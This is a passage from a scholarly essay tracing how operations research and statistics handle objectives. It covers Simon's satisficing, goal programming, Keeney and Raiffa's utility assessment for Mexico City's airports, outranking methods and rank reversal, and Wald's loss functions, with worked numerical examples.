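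Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) make several of the same points in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*. They argue that anyone who specifies an objective makes value judgments, and they list six problems that users of optimization may neglect. One is that the model leaves out or misstates something people value. Another is that it treats a decision as separate from others that it affects. Hitch and McKean had described both problems seventy years earlier, so the field has neglected them more in its practice than in its literature.

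Laufer and colleagues are more original on whose objective it is. Hitch wrote mainly about an analyst and a customer, but they also consider people who have different goals and no part in the decision. For example, a model that chooses a regulatory fine may represent it as a single number and leave out the officials and deliberations that normally produce it. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating the resulting optimum as a justification in itself.

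Stigler's diet suggests a reason to write the objective down still. A dietitian's menu mixes nourishment with taste and prestige, so a critic cannot easily see how much each adds to the price. Stigler's covers only nourishment, so anyone who thinks variety matters can add it and see what it costs, as the man who disliked beans found that his dislike cost him 5 cents. Likewise, people could reject the count of planes shot down once someone had asked what it was supposed to measure. A planner who follows ground rules may be making the same trade-offs without anyone being able to identify them.

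This defense depends on the critic reaching someone who can change the objective. In the simplest of Morse and Kimball's cases, soldiers stood in line to wash their mess kits in two tubs and rinse them in two others, although washing took three times as long as rinsing. An analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and on most days the line disappeared. Many soldiers had probably noticed the same thing, but nobody who could rearrange the tubs had heard it from them.

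INFORMS (2025), the professional society for operations research, published a similar story about a technology company that judged its service by average delivery time. When the company expanded into smaller markets, customers there had a worse experience, but the average still looked excellent. The article recommends breaking such figures down by region or type of customer. Methods that keep several goals separate can also help, but an analyst has to suspect that there is a problem the average doesn't show before using either approach.

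## Operations research: goal programming and multi-criteria decision analysis

Many people have several goals and cannot say how much of one they would give up for another. Economists and operations researchers have developed methods for them. Some set a target or a minimum for each goal, and others compare the options two at a time. One school instead asks the decision maker enough questions to combine the goals into a single number.

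### Good enough

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that economic theory requires people to put a value on every possible outcome and rank them all consistently. He saw no evidence that anyone does this, or could, when a choice is at all complex. Simon, an economist and political scientist who also helped found artificial intelligence, drafted the paper as a consultant to RAND, where Hitch and McKean were then writing about criteria.

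In the simplest version of Simon's alternative, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A woman selling a house might decide to take any offer of at least $15,000. An economist would object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, so she must care about more than reaching $15,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so she may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before she knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. Economists now call this approach *satisficing*. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing”* (Brown, 2004) traces it to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

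A seller who knew how likely each future offer was could calculate the best minimum price. Simon showed that each day it equals the average price she can expect if she refuses that day's offer. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to sell on the third. She can expect an average of $15,000 on the last day, so on the second she should refuse anything lower. If she follows that rule, she can expect an average of $16,250 by waiting past the first day, so that is her minimum on the first. Simon doubted that most sellers know this much. He thought they start with a high minimum, watch the offers and adjust. This minimum, their *aspiration level*, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the objective changes as they learn.

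Someone with several goals can satisfice too. Simon imagined a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no common unit for them. She can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all four, without deciding how many dollars a mild winter is worth. Classical theory, Simon wrote, "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples." Zadeh made a similar complaint about control engineers three years later.

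Satisficing also saves much calculation. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon tried looking only for moves that led to a clearly won position, and in two test positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. He noted that linear programmers can similarly replace the goal of maximizing profit with a constraint that profit exceed some amount, and then accept any plan that satisfies all the constraints.

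An economist might describe satisficing as optimizing with search costs included. Simon agreed that there would be a best amount of persistence if people could measure payoffs and search costs in the same unit, but he argued that they usually don't know these costs and have no weights for comparing their goals. His rule does have a gap, because a job hunter who takes the first job that meets her four minimums may miss one that is better in every respect, even if that offer is already in her mailbox.

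### Hitting targets

Also in 1955, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson published *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, which used linear programming to estimate parameters where the usual method of least squares was difficult or impossible to apply. Suppose a company wants a formula that stays close to what its executives now earn but never pays anyone more than their boss. Least squares has no simple way to impose the second condition, but a linear program can impose it while minimizing the total gap between the formula and current salaries. It does this by splitting each gap into a shortfall and an excess, neither of which can be negative.

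Charnes and Cooper later used the same device for plans with several targets and called it *goal programming*. If *gᵢ* is the target for goal *i* and *fᵢ*(*x*) is what plan *x* achieves, the planner minimizes

Σ (*aᵢnᵢ* + *bᵢpᵢ*), where *fᵢ*(*x*) + *nᵢ* − *pᵢ* = *gᵢ* and *nᵢ*, *pᵢ* ≥ 0.

Here *nᵢ* is the shortfall, *pᵢ* is the excess, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are their weights. A planner who doesn't mind exceeding a target sets *bᵢ* to zero.

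Suppose a clinic has 40 hours of nursing time a week. A checkup takes an hour and a vaccination takes 15 minutes. The director's targets are 30 checkups and 80 vaccinations, which would take 50 hours. Each hour she moves from vaccinations to checkups adds one checkup and loses four vaccinations. If she counts a missed checkup and a missed vaccination equally, the best plan is 20 checkups and 80 vaccinations. If she counts a missed checkup five times as much, the best plan is 30 checkups and 40 vaccinations.

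The deviations are therefore added together, so the director still has to decide how many missed vaccinations count as much as one missed checkup. She may do this without noticing, through her choice of units. If she counts vaccinations in boxes of ten doses and gives a missed box the same weight as a missed checkup, each missed vaccination counts a tenth as much as a missed checkup, and "equal weights" lead to 30 checkups instead of 20.

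In another version of goal programming, the planner ranks the goals in strict order. She gets as close as possible to the first target, and then as close as possible to the second without giving up anything on the first. She doesn't have to choose weights, but she also can't give up a little on the first goal to gain a lot on the second. Suppose illness among the nurses cuts the week to 30 hours, while a faster procedure lets them give ten vaccinations an hour. If checkups come first, the clinic provides 30 checkups and no vaccinations, although giving up eight checkups would free enough time for all 80 vaccinations. With a weight of five on checkups, the director would have made that trade.

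A single number can sometimes represent strict priority too. Because the clinic treats whole numbers of patients, a weight of 81 on each missed checkup ranks every pair of shortfalls exactly as strict priority does. Representing strict priority by one number for each plan is impossible only when the quantities can vary continuously.

A target set too low can waste staff time. Suppose the director had cautiously asked for only 15 checkups and 60 vaccinations. The nurses could meet both targets in 30 of their 40 hours and do ten more checkups in the other ten. But a plan with the extra checkups would rank no higher than one without them, because neither has a shortfall. If she had also penalized excesses, the plan with more checkups would rank lower. She can avoid leaving hours unused by running a second calculation to look for a plan that is better on one goal and no worse on the other.

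### The compromise that no weights select

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. For the clinic, 25 checkups and 60 vaccinations dominates 15 checkups and 60 vaccinations. An option is *Pareto-optimal*, a term named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no available option dominates it. Nobody with these goals has a reason to choose a dominated option, so analysts often begin by removing the dominated ones. The remaining options may still differ greatly, and many analysts compare them with a weighted sum.

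A weighted sum can miss some non-dominated plans. Suppose a town rates three plans from 0 to 10 on housing and on parks. The first scores (10, 0), the second (0, 10) and the third (4, 4), so none dominates another. If housing has weight *w* and parks 1 − *w*, the plans' weighted scores are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the two weights is always at least a half, so one of the first two plans always scores at least 5, and no choice of weights selects the third.

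The extreme plans do well under the sum because a coin toss between them would average 5 on each goal, which beats the compromise's 4. That average may matter little to a town that will build only once, since it would end up with either no housing or no parks. Other rules select the compromise. If each goal must score at least 3, it is the only satisfactory plan. If the target is 5 for each goal, the compromise falls short by a total of 2 and each extreme plan by 5. But an analyst who tries many weights in the sum and shows the town council each winner will never show it the compromise. Reinforcement learning researchers who add several rewards together can miss good compromises in the same way.

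### A utility function for Mexico City's airports

Howard Raiffa, a mathematician at Harvard, spent a summer at RAND in the mid-1960s studying and criticizing the methods in its reports. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that analysts often paid too little attention to competing objectives and so misspecified the function they optimized. Hitch had made much the same complaint a decade before that summer. Raiffa still wanted analysts to combine the objectives into a single number, but more carefully. He had used a crude version of this method in 1957, when he and his wife compared Harvard with Columbia on ten objectives and Harvard came out well ahead.

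Raiffa and his student Ralph Keeney developed the method and published it in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* in 1976. The analyst interviews the decision maker and constructs a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over several *attributes*, which measure how far each objective is achieved. Asking about every combination of attributes would take far too long. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney 1975) explains two conditions that let the analyst ask about only one or two at a time. Under *preferential independence*, the trade-off between two attributes, such as cost and noise, doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Under *utility independence*, the decision maker's attitude to gambles on one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others.

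When enough of these conditions hold, the utility function has one of two forms:

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + … + *kₙuₙ*

1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁) × … × (1 + *kkₙuₙ*)

Each *uᵢ* is the utility of one attribute, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The first form applies if the constants *kᵢ* add up to 1. Otherwise the second form applies, with *k* chosen so that an option with every attribute at its best level has a utility of 1.

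To find the constant for housing, an analyst could offer the town's mayor a choice between perfect housing with no parks and a gamble that gives her either perfect housing and parks or neither. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of getting both is 20 percent, and gives the same answer for parks. Both constants are then 0.2, and the second form becomes

*u* = 0.2*u*₁ + 0.2*u*₂ + 0.6*u*₁*u*₂.

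If each *uᵢ* is the score divided by ten, the extreme plans have a utility of 0.2 and the compromise has a utility of 0.256. Maximizing a single number can therefore lead to the compromise, provided that the number reflects how much less the mayor values housing without parks.

The best-known application began in 1971, when Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. Three consultants, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and Richard de Neufville, spent a total of 50 man-days on the project, according to *Airport Development for Mexico City*, a chapter of Keeney and Raiffa's book. The first model compared ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights among different airports, using six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, access time, noise and social disruption. The team estimated the probabilities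 of each strategy's results and assessed a utility function for Mexico's Director of Airports.

In an interview of this kind, the analyst asks about imaginary choices. An analyst might ask whether the director would prefer an average trip to the airport of 50 minutes or a coin toss between 20 minutes and 90, and then vary the 50 until the director had no preference. If that happened at 60 minutes, the analyst would have one point on the director's utility curve for access time, with a utility halfway between those of the best and worst times. It would also show that the director dislikes this risk, because the coin toss averages 55 minutes.

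A second model dealt with how the government should proceed and added less tangible factors such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard and wrote a dissertation on airport planning in Toronto, has compared the advice with what happened. The ministry wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometers to the north. Raiffa recommended improving the existing airport before making such a large commitment. According to Keeney, the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations, but its effect on the final decision was unclear.

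The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction, and the government revoked the expropriation in 2001. Meanwhile, the old airport grew until it could handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. A later government began building a $13 billion airport at Texcoco, the next government canceled it during construction, and a new airport opened in the municipality of Zumpango in 2022. Borins thinks Raiffa was prescient, and the history favors a plan that allowed for waiting. But flexibility was not among the first model's six attributes, so a team that had stopped with that model might have missed a strong reason to wait.

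The utility function also came from one official, the Director of Airports. It included noise, but the Director decided how much the interests of people under the flight path counted. Some later studies asked more people. In a study of nuclear power plants in New England, Gros interviewed people who knew the interests of environmentalists, utility companies, regulators and local groups, and assessed a separate utility function for each group. Krischer used a questionnaire to assess the utility functions of 89 clinicians and 30 parents of children with cleft lip and palate, and found little difference between the two groups.

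There is some evidence that the interviews capture what people want. Yntema and Klem assessed twenty Air Force pilots' utility functions for how safe it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations to choose between and concluded that his utility function predicted his choices satisfactorily. Keeney had a similar experience with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and had to balance shortages against expired blood. He came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences mattered more than training in mathematics.

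Keeney considered the measurement of preferences the weakest part of decision analysis. He wrote that analysts might spend several man-years modeling the consequences and then leave the decision maker perhaps a week to sort out what he wanted. Keeney proposed moving a few man-months from the first task to the second. Measuring preferences this way produces a scalar objective that stays fixed while the analyst compares the options, as in Russell's standard model. But the method consists largely of finding out what people want, and Russell says these fields have little to offer on that question.

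### Outranking

Bernard Roy, a French mathematician who developed the first ELECTRE methods in the 1960s, doubted that clients have a utility function for an interviewer to uncover. He thought they construct their preferences during the analysis, as they learn what the options are and consider questions they have never asked themselves. His methods compare options in pairs and allow the answer that neither is better.

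Suppose a woman is choosing between an apartment on Elm Street, which costs $1,000 a month and is 40 minutes from work, and one on Main Street, which costs $1,200 and is 20 minutes from work. She gives rent a weight of 0.55 and commuting 0.45. In a simple version of ELECTRE, one apartment *outranks* another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the weight, say half, and is not far worse on any other criterion. Elm Street passes the first test because it is cheaper. But she vetoes any apartment whose commute is more than 15 minutes longer than the other's, so Elm Street fails the second. Main Street fails the first test because commuting carries only 0.45 of the weight. Neither apartment outranks the other, so they are *incomparable*.

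Being unable to compare them is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a dollar off the rent on Elm Street would make her choose it, but in the ELECTRE comparison a dollar doesn't change the result. The weights also work more like votes than exchange rates, so she never has to say how many dollars a minute is worth.

A supporter of Roy can say that this more accurately reflects what she has decided. In Keeney's additive form, a low enough rent can make up for a long commute, and the calculation produces a winner even if she hasn't decided on that trade-off. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students ranked bets differently depending on the question, which is evidence that the person being interviewed may have no settled ranking.

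Raiffa expected inconsistent answers too. When he asked experts for probabilities, he phrased the questions in more than one way and showed the experts where their answers conflicted, to make them think harder. Some critics thought it wrong to build a logical system on such imperfect data. Savage answered, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." The same defense applies to preferences. The woman still has to choose an apartment, and if the analyst tells her that the apartments are incomparable, she must make the hardest part of the choice alone.

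The two schools are closer on constructed preferences than this contrast suggests. In *Remembering Howard Raiffa*, Keeney (2016) endorses Irv LaValle's summary of Raiffa's message, that analysis calls on people to "constructively supply their own preferences." Raiffa wanted people to reach a consistent ranking, while Roy accepted that they might not.

Bouyssou and Pirlot say that outranking methods are popular among practitioners, and study measurement models that allow incomplete and intransitive preferences. Intransitivity arises because criteria can produce the same kind of cycle as Arrow's three voters.

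### An extra apartment

Clients often want a complete ranking, so some outranking methods convert the pairwise comparisons into one. PROMETHEE II, a relative of ELECTRE, gives each option a net score. In its simplest form, the score is the weight of the criteria on which the option beats a rival minus the weight of those on which it loses, summed over all rivals. Suppose the woman now sees a third apartment, on Oak Street.

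| Apartment | Rent | Commute | Net score without Oak Street | Net score with Oak Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | $1,000 | 40 minutes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Main Street | $1,200 | 20 minutes | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Oak Street | $1,300 | 30 minutes | | −1.1 |

Oak Street is more expensive than Main Street and farther from work, so she has no reason to rent it. But adding it to the comparison moves Main Street from second place to first, because Main Street is better than Oak Street on both criteria, while Elm Street is better only on rent. Critics call this *rank reversal*, and it is the kind of result that Arrow's third condition rules out.

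Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives by using some ELECTRE methods*, looked for ranking irregularities in ELECTRE II and III using three tests. One test replaces a losing option with a worse one and checks whether the winner stays the same. They found what they called rather significant rates of irregularity in randomly generated problems and real cases. In a reply, Figueira and Roy (2009), in *A note on the paper*, accepted that the tests had identified some limitations but argued for a different philosophy of interpreting the results.

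If preferences are constructed, a new option can reasonably change them. Seeing Oak Street might make the woman realize how much she dislikes commuting and lead her to give it more weight. In the table, however, her weights and her view of each pair stay the same, so constructed preferences do not explain the reversal, which comes entirely from adding up the scores. Whether Elm Street outranks Main Street in a pairwise comparison doesn't depend on Oak Street, but the pairwise comparisons may not produce a ranking.

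ELECTRE TRI avoids part of the problem by sorting options into ordered categories, such as good, acceptable and poor. It compares each option with fixed profiles instead of with the other options, so adding another apartment cannot move Elm Street into a different category. Bouyssou and Marchant (2014) found cases where the original version gives results that fit poorly with intuition, and proposed a variant.

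An analyst who uses additive utilities can also cause a reversal by rescaling the scores without adjusting the weights. Suppose he gives the best apartment on each criterion a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others in proportion. With two apartments, Elm Street scores 0.55 and Main Street 0.45. When he adds Oak Street and rescales the rents, Main Street's rent is no longer the worst, so its total rises to 0.63 while Elm Street's stays at 0.55. But the gap between the best and worst rents has grown from $200 to $300, so rent should count one and a half times as much relative to commuting. With that correction, Elm Street still wins. Keeney and Raiffa's method prevents this reversal if the analyst fixes the scales before assessing the weights.

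Different methods often agree. *A comment on ‘Rank Disagreement’* (1997) discusses a large simulation in which Buede and Maxwell compared multi-attribute value theory with the analytic hierarchy process. The first is a version of Keeney and Raiffa's approach without risk, and the second calculates weights from pairwise comparisons. The two methods agreed reasonably well on the best option, and the comment shows that they would have agreed completely if the second had used either of two modified procedures. But a simulation tests only the formulas, and real clients may also answer each method's questions differently, as the students did with bets and prices.

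Researchers are still working on rank reversal. Kerboui, Abbas and Pirlot (2025) investigate it for options whose scores are known only as a range, such as a commute of 20 to 35 minutes. *Evaluating the PROMETHEE II ranking quality* (Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet, 2026), presented in April, proposes an index for users of net scores and compares it with the proportion of pairs open to reversal. The index is the share of the pairwise preferences that cancel out within a pair and could be removed without changing any option's net score. Between Elm Street and Main Street, a weight of 0.55 favors one and 0.45 favors the other. Taking 0.45 off each side removes 90 percent of the preference and leaves the net scores at 0.1 and −0.1, so the index is 90 percent. With Oak Street included, it falls to 60 percent, because Main Street beats Oak Street on both criteria and nothing in that pair cancels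 out.

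## Statistics: Wald's loss function and its critics

Someone estimating a single quantity wants only to come close to it, but she must still decide how much worse a large error is than a small one. Suppose a surveyor measures a distance three times and gets 10, 11 and 15 meters. The average, 12, minimizes the sum of the squared errors, while the middle value, 11, minimizes the sum of their absolute values.

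Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the loss from an error by its absolute size, and Carl Friedrich Gauss measured it by the square. Gauss gave his reasons in a paper that the bibliography *Carl Friedrich Gauss* dates to February 1821. *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (Neyman, 1956) quotes them at length. Gauss compared estimation to a game of chance in which the player can only lose. Each error brings a loss, and the risk of the game is the expected loss. He said that the loss to assign to each error was not obvious and depended partly on our judgment. The loss could not be the error itself, because an error of −3 would then count as a gain. Of the infinitely many functions that are always positive, he preferred the simplest, which he took to be the square. He considered Laplace's choice no less arbitrary than his own.

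Gauss therefore presented squared error as a convenience. According to Sheynin, Gauss also hinted at other advantages but did not elaborate. Squared error is convenient partly because a sum of squares is smooth and can often be minimized by solving linear equations. A sum of absolute errors has corners, which made it awkward to minimize before methods such as linear programming existed.

### Wald's general problem

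The mathematician Abraham Wald turned Gauss's game into a general theory. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds all its main concepts in a paper from 1939, though not always under their later names. Wald explained the theory in lectures at Notre Dame in 1941 and most fully in a 1950 book. Statisticians had concentrated on testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, but Wald pointed out in the published lectures, *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (1942), that many practical problems are of neither kind. For example, a manufacturer may need to know whether the quality of a product is too low, too high or within limits.

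Wald's theory starts with a set of possible states of the world and a set of possible decisions. A *weight function* W(θ, *d*) gives the loss from making decision *d* when the true state is θ, and is zero if the decision is correct. A rule δ turns the data *x* into a decision. Its *risk* is the average loss

R(θ, δ) = E[W(θ, δ(*x*))],

where the average is over all the data that state θ might produce. Nobody knows the true state, so the risk of a rule is a list of numbers, one for each state.

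Suppose a manufacturer makes light bulbs in batches. In a good batch 10 percent of the bulbs are duds, and in a bad batch 60 percent are. He tests one bulb and then ships or scraps the batch. Scrapping a good batch costs him $100, and shipping a bad one costs him $200 in refunds.

| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | $0 | $200 |
| Always scrap | $100 | $0 |
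| Ship if the bulb works | $10 | $80 |
| Ship if the bulb is a dud | $90 | $120 |

Shipping when the bulb is a dud is worse in both states than shipping when it works. Wald called a rule *admissible* if no other rule is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. He thought there was scarcely any argument against using only admissible rules, but there are usually many of them. A *complete class*, an idea Wald credited to the statistician Erich Lehmann, is a set of rules that contains a better alternative to every rule outside it. Here, one such class consists of the first three rules in the table and the rules that choose at random between shipping when the bulb works and either always shipping or always scrapping. The manufacturer can ignore every other rule, including tossing a coin to decide whether to ship or scrap without a test.

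To choose within the class, the manufacturer could give each state a probability and minimize the average risk. Wald found this very reasonable in principle but doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct such probabilities. He preferred the *minimax* rule, which has the smallest maximum risk. Under this rule, the manufacturer scraps every batch whose bulb is a dud and, at random, 7 out of every 17 whose bulb works. His risk is then about $47 whether the batch is good or bad. Wald liked this because the manufacturer knows his risk exactly without knowing the state. He admitted, though, that any definition of the "best" rule is somewhat arbitrary.

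The minimax rule depends heavily on the refunds. If shipping a bad batch cost $20 instead of $200, the rule would be to ship every batch whose bulb works and 1 in 11 of those whose bulb is a dud.

### Who sets the weight function

Wald told his audience at Notre Dame that how to choose the weight function is "not a mathematical nor statistical" question. In the next sentence he nevertheless left the choice to the statistician, who must first determine the relative importance of all possible errors for the purposes of the investigation. He added that in industry an error's importance can often be expressed in money.

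Wald's theory therefore takes the loss as given, though a statistician who uses the theory need not. Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that he is not aware of Wald explaining how to construct a loss in practice. This fits Russell's harsher charge that statistics has little to offer on how to identify what people want. Later statisticians have discussed how to choose a loss. Christian Hennig and Mahmut Kutlukaya describe the choice as translating a researcher's informal aim into mathematics, and they argue that nobody can make it by solving another mathematical decision problem. They illustrate this with a case study about where a restaurant chain should put its branches.

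Wald sometimes chose weights for the sake of the theory. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), he dropped his earlier assumption that the weight function is continuous, to include functions that are 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. He granted that continuity may seem reasonable in practice, but considered the simplified functions theoretically interesting. If a statistician uses one to test whether an average is exactly zero, accepting zero is equally bad whether the true average is 0.001 or 50. Few people would want that. Machine learning researchers usually replace this loss with others that are easier to minimize.

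The manufacturer may also be unsure of his loss. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, explain that Wald's states can cover different loss functions as well as different ways the data might arise. The manufacturer could thus include one state in which a bad batch costs $200 in refunds and another in which it costs $20. Wald's framework can therefore represent uncertainty about the objective, though the manufacturer would learn nothing about refunds by testing more bulbs.

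Even a manufacturer who knows his loss may not want to judge rules by its average. A sure loss of $47 and a 1 percent chance of losing $4,700 have the same risk in Wald's sense, but the second could bankrupt a small firm. Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to look only at the average, and suggest also comparing other features of the losses, such as the amount that a rule's loss exceeds only 10 percent of the time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies averaging utilities, but it does not justify averaging losses measured in dollars or squared meters.

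### When the loss decides the answer

A mechanic thinks a repair will take 1 day with probability 0.4, 2 days with probability 0.3 and 10 days with probability 0.3. A customer asks how long it will take and wants one number.

| Estimate | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24.6 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 2 days | 19.6 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 4 days | 15.6 | 3.6 | 100% |

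The best estimate depends on the loss function, even though the mechanic's beliefs about the repair stay the same. Under squared error, it is 4 days, the mean, although the repair cannot take 4 days. Under absolute error, it is 2 days, the median. If all wrong answers are equally bad, it is 1 day, the most likely value. The newspaper seller's costs make an estimate that is too low three times as bad as one that is too high, and with those costs the best estimate is 10 days.

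The choice matters much less if the errors are Gaussian. Sherman (1958), in *Non-mean-square error criteria*, observed that engineers often described criteria other than squared error as physically significant, then set them aside because the mathematics was unmanageable. He proved that this did no harm for Gaussian signals, because all such criteria in three then-recent textbooks led to the same predictor as squared error, the one devised by Norbert Wiener. According to Obermayer and Muckler, the result covers any criterion that treats positive and negative errors alike and increases with their size. It also holds for some non-Gaussian signals.

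A Gaussian curve is symmetric and has a single peak, so its mean, median and most likely value are the same. If an estimate moves away from the center, errors larger than any given size become more likely, so the move is no improvement under any criterion of Sherman's kind. Brown (1962) extended the result to criteria that treat positive and negative errors differently, for linear predictors whose errors average zero. Under such criteria, someone who is free to aim high or low should still do so. For example, if demand for the seller's newspapers were Gaussian, she should order about 0.67 standard deviations more than the average demand.

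The textbook writers apparently knew that squared error was a surrogate, and Sherman gave them a reason not to worry about it. But that reason depends on a belief about the world. An engineer who uses squared error because the signals are Gaussian is relying on her model instead of deciding what she wants, and if the model is wrong, she has to decide.

### Ten drugs and one total

Suppose a laboratory measures the effects of ten unrelated drugs once each, and every measurement has an independent Gaussian error with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each effect is its measurement. The expected squared error is then 1 for each drug and 10 in total. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator with a lower expected total whatever the true effects are. It multiplies every measurement by

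1 − 8/(*x*₁² + … + *x*₁₀²),

where *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the measurements and 8 is the number of drugs minus 2. If the squares add up to 20, for example, every estimate is 40 percent smaller than its measurement. The obvious estimator is therefore inadmissible for this loss, even though the drugs have nothing to do with one another.

The result depends on adding up the errors. Manski and Tetenov state it for a sum of squared losses over at least three quantities. Suppose nine of the drugs do nothing and the tenth has an effect of 3. James and Stein's method reduces the expected total from 10 to about 6.0. For each useless drug, the expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.35, but for the drug that works it rises from 1 to about 2.8, because the method shrinks the measurement of the one real effect when the other nine measurements are close to zero.

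This helps a laboratory that wants a good average record, but not a patient who takes the tenth drug. By adding up the squared errors, the laboratory lets a better estimate for a useless drug make up for a worse one for a drug that works. Ashley (1990), writing about estimators of this kind, points out that mean squared error is of particular interest only if the loss is squared error, and calls that assumption "quite arbitrary."

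### Whether science has a loss function

During the war Wald had developed a method of inspecting mass-produced goods, and many of his examples came from industry. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who had pioneered the design of experiments, thought that this way of thinking had no place in science. In 1955 he accused Wald, Neyman, Egon Pearson and others of confusing research with acceptance sampling, in which a factory tests a few items to decide whether to take the whole lot. According to Neyman's summary of the article, Fisher considered a "cost function for faulty judgments" appropriate to Russian and American mentalities. Fisher's better argument was that nobody can foresee the consequences of a scientific result. A physicist who measures the strength of a metal doesn't know whether someone will use the figure to build a bridge or a toy.

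The blog post *R.A. Fisher* (2018) reproduces Pearson's reply that no Russian ideas about five-year plans had suddenly descended on British soil. It was worse than that, he joked, because the original heresy was his own. Neyman answered that the cost function came from Laplace and Gauss, and that Francis Edgeworth had later taken it up in Britain. He admitted that he and Pearson had overlooked this history in 1933. The history rebuts the remark about nationalities but not the argument about consequences, since Gauss had said that the loss was partly a matter of judgment.

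Neyman drew a stronger example from Fisher's own field. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates ran trials of several fertilizers at once, partly to see whether the effect of one depended on another. If a test found no significant interaction, they reported the average effect of each fertilizer as if there were none. Yates wrote that these averages "may be taken" as the appropriate measures, and Neyman asked whether this was inductive reasoning or a decision to take a certain action. Early trials repeated each combination three times or fewer. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with only three repetitions, seriously misleading results could be far more common than the significance level implied. He was pleased to find Fisher considering six repetitions in a later book. Anyone who chooses between three and six is weighing the cost of extra plots against the harm of missing an interaction, even without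 writing down a loss function.

In a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960 as "Conclusions vs Decisions," the American statistician John Tukey tried to define where each side's approach applied. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, reports that Tukey worried about decision theory trying to take over all of statistics. Tukey defined a decision as acting "for the present as if" something were true, and a conclusion as a statement that scientists accept until unusually strong evidence counts against it. A doctor with a sick patient has to decide tonight, while the readers of a journal can wait for another experiment. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the categories clear as descriptions but not clear enough for him to choose a statistical method.

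A scientist who draws conclusions still needs a standard of evidence, usually a 5 percent significance level. Wald pointed out that when one rejection region is best against every alternative, the weight function affects only the size of that region, which is the significance level. An observer can therefore infer a loss from the significance level. Suppose a drug either does nothing or has an effect twice as large as the standard error of its measurement. A researcher who announces an effect whenever the measurement exceeds 1.645 standard errors will be wrong 5 percent of the time if the drug does nothing, and will miss the effect 36 percent of the time if it works. This is the minimax rule for someone who considers a false alarm about seven times as bad as a miss.

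Now suppose a larger trial halves the standard error. At the same 5 percent level, the researcher misses the effect less than 1 percent of the time. The rule is now minimax for someone who considers a miss more than five times as bad as a false alarm, although the drug and its patients are the same. Fisher could say that this loss is only an attributed objective and that the researcher was following a convention. That is probably right, but then the convention does not express a settled view of how bad each error is.

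Tukey's fears did not come true in the social sciences. Lakens observes that most statistics textbooks in those fields do not discuss decision theory. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) calls on statisticians to do much more to make classical decision theory relevant and practical. Russell's account of statistics as minimizing expected loss therefore fits Wald's theory better than it fits the statistics that many scientists learn.

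### Forecasters who don't know the score

Two analysts may agree completely on how likely each repair time is, yet one forecasts 4 days and the other 2. The first will do better on average if their manager scores the forecasts by squared error, and the second will if he uses absolute error. He might conclude that one of them knows more about repairs, when they have only guessed differently about how he would score them.

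Tilmann Gneiting criticized this practice in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011). He showed that comparing forecasts by an average error can be seriously misleading unless the measure matches the forecaster's task. He recommends either telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance or asking them for a particular feature of their beliefs, such as the mean or the median, and scoring them by a rule that rewards reporting it truthfully. Squared error does this for the mean and absolute error for the median. No such rule exists for some features, such as expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk that averages the losses in, say, the worst 5 percent of cases.

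Forecasters could also report all their probabilities and let each user apply her own loss function. The mechanic's customer could then work out that she should rent a car for ten days if being without one would cause her serious problems. This also partly answers Fisher's point about unforeseen uses, because the physicist can publish the uncertainty in a measurement without knowing who will use it. But customers who ask for one number often do so because they do not want to do the calculation.

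### Wald's theory in policy

Wald influenced the founders of econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote one of its founding works in 1944, thanked Wald in the preface. But Manski reports that econometricians did not take up Wald's theory of decisions. They usually estimate a model and then choose the policy that would be best if the estimate were exactly right, a practice Manski calls "as-if optimization." He wants them to judge this practice by how well it performs in every state of the world they consider possible, including those in which the model is wrong.

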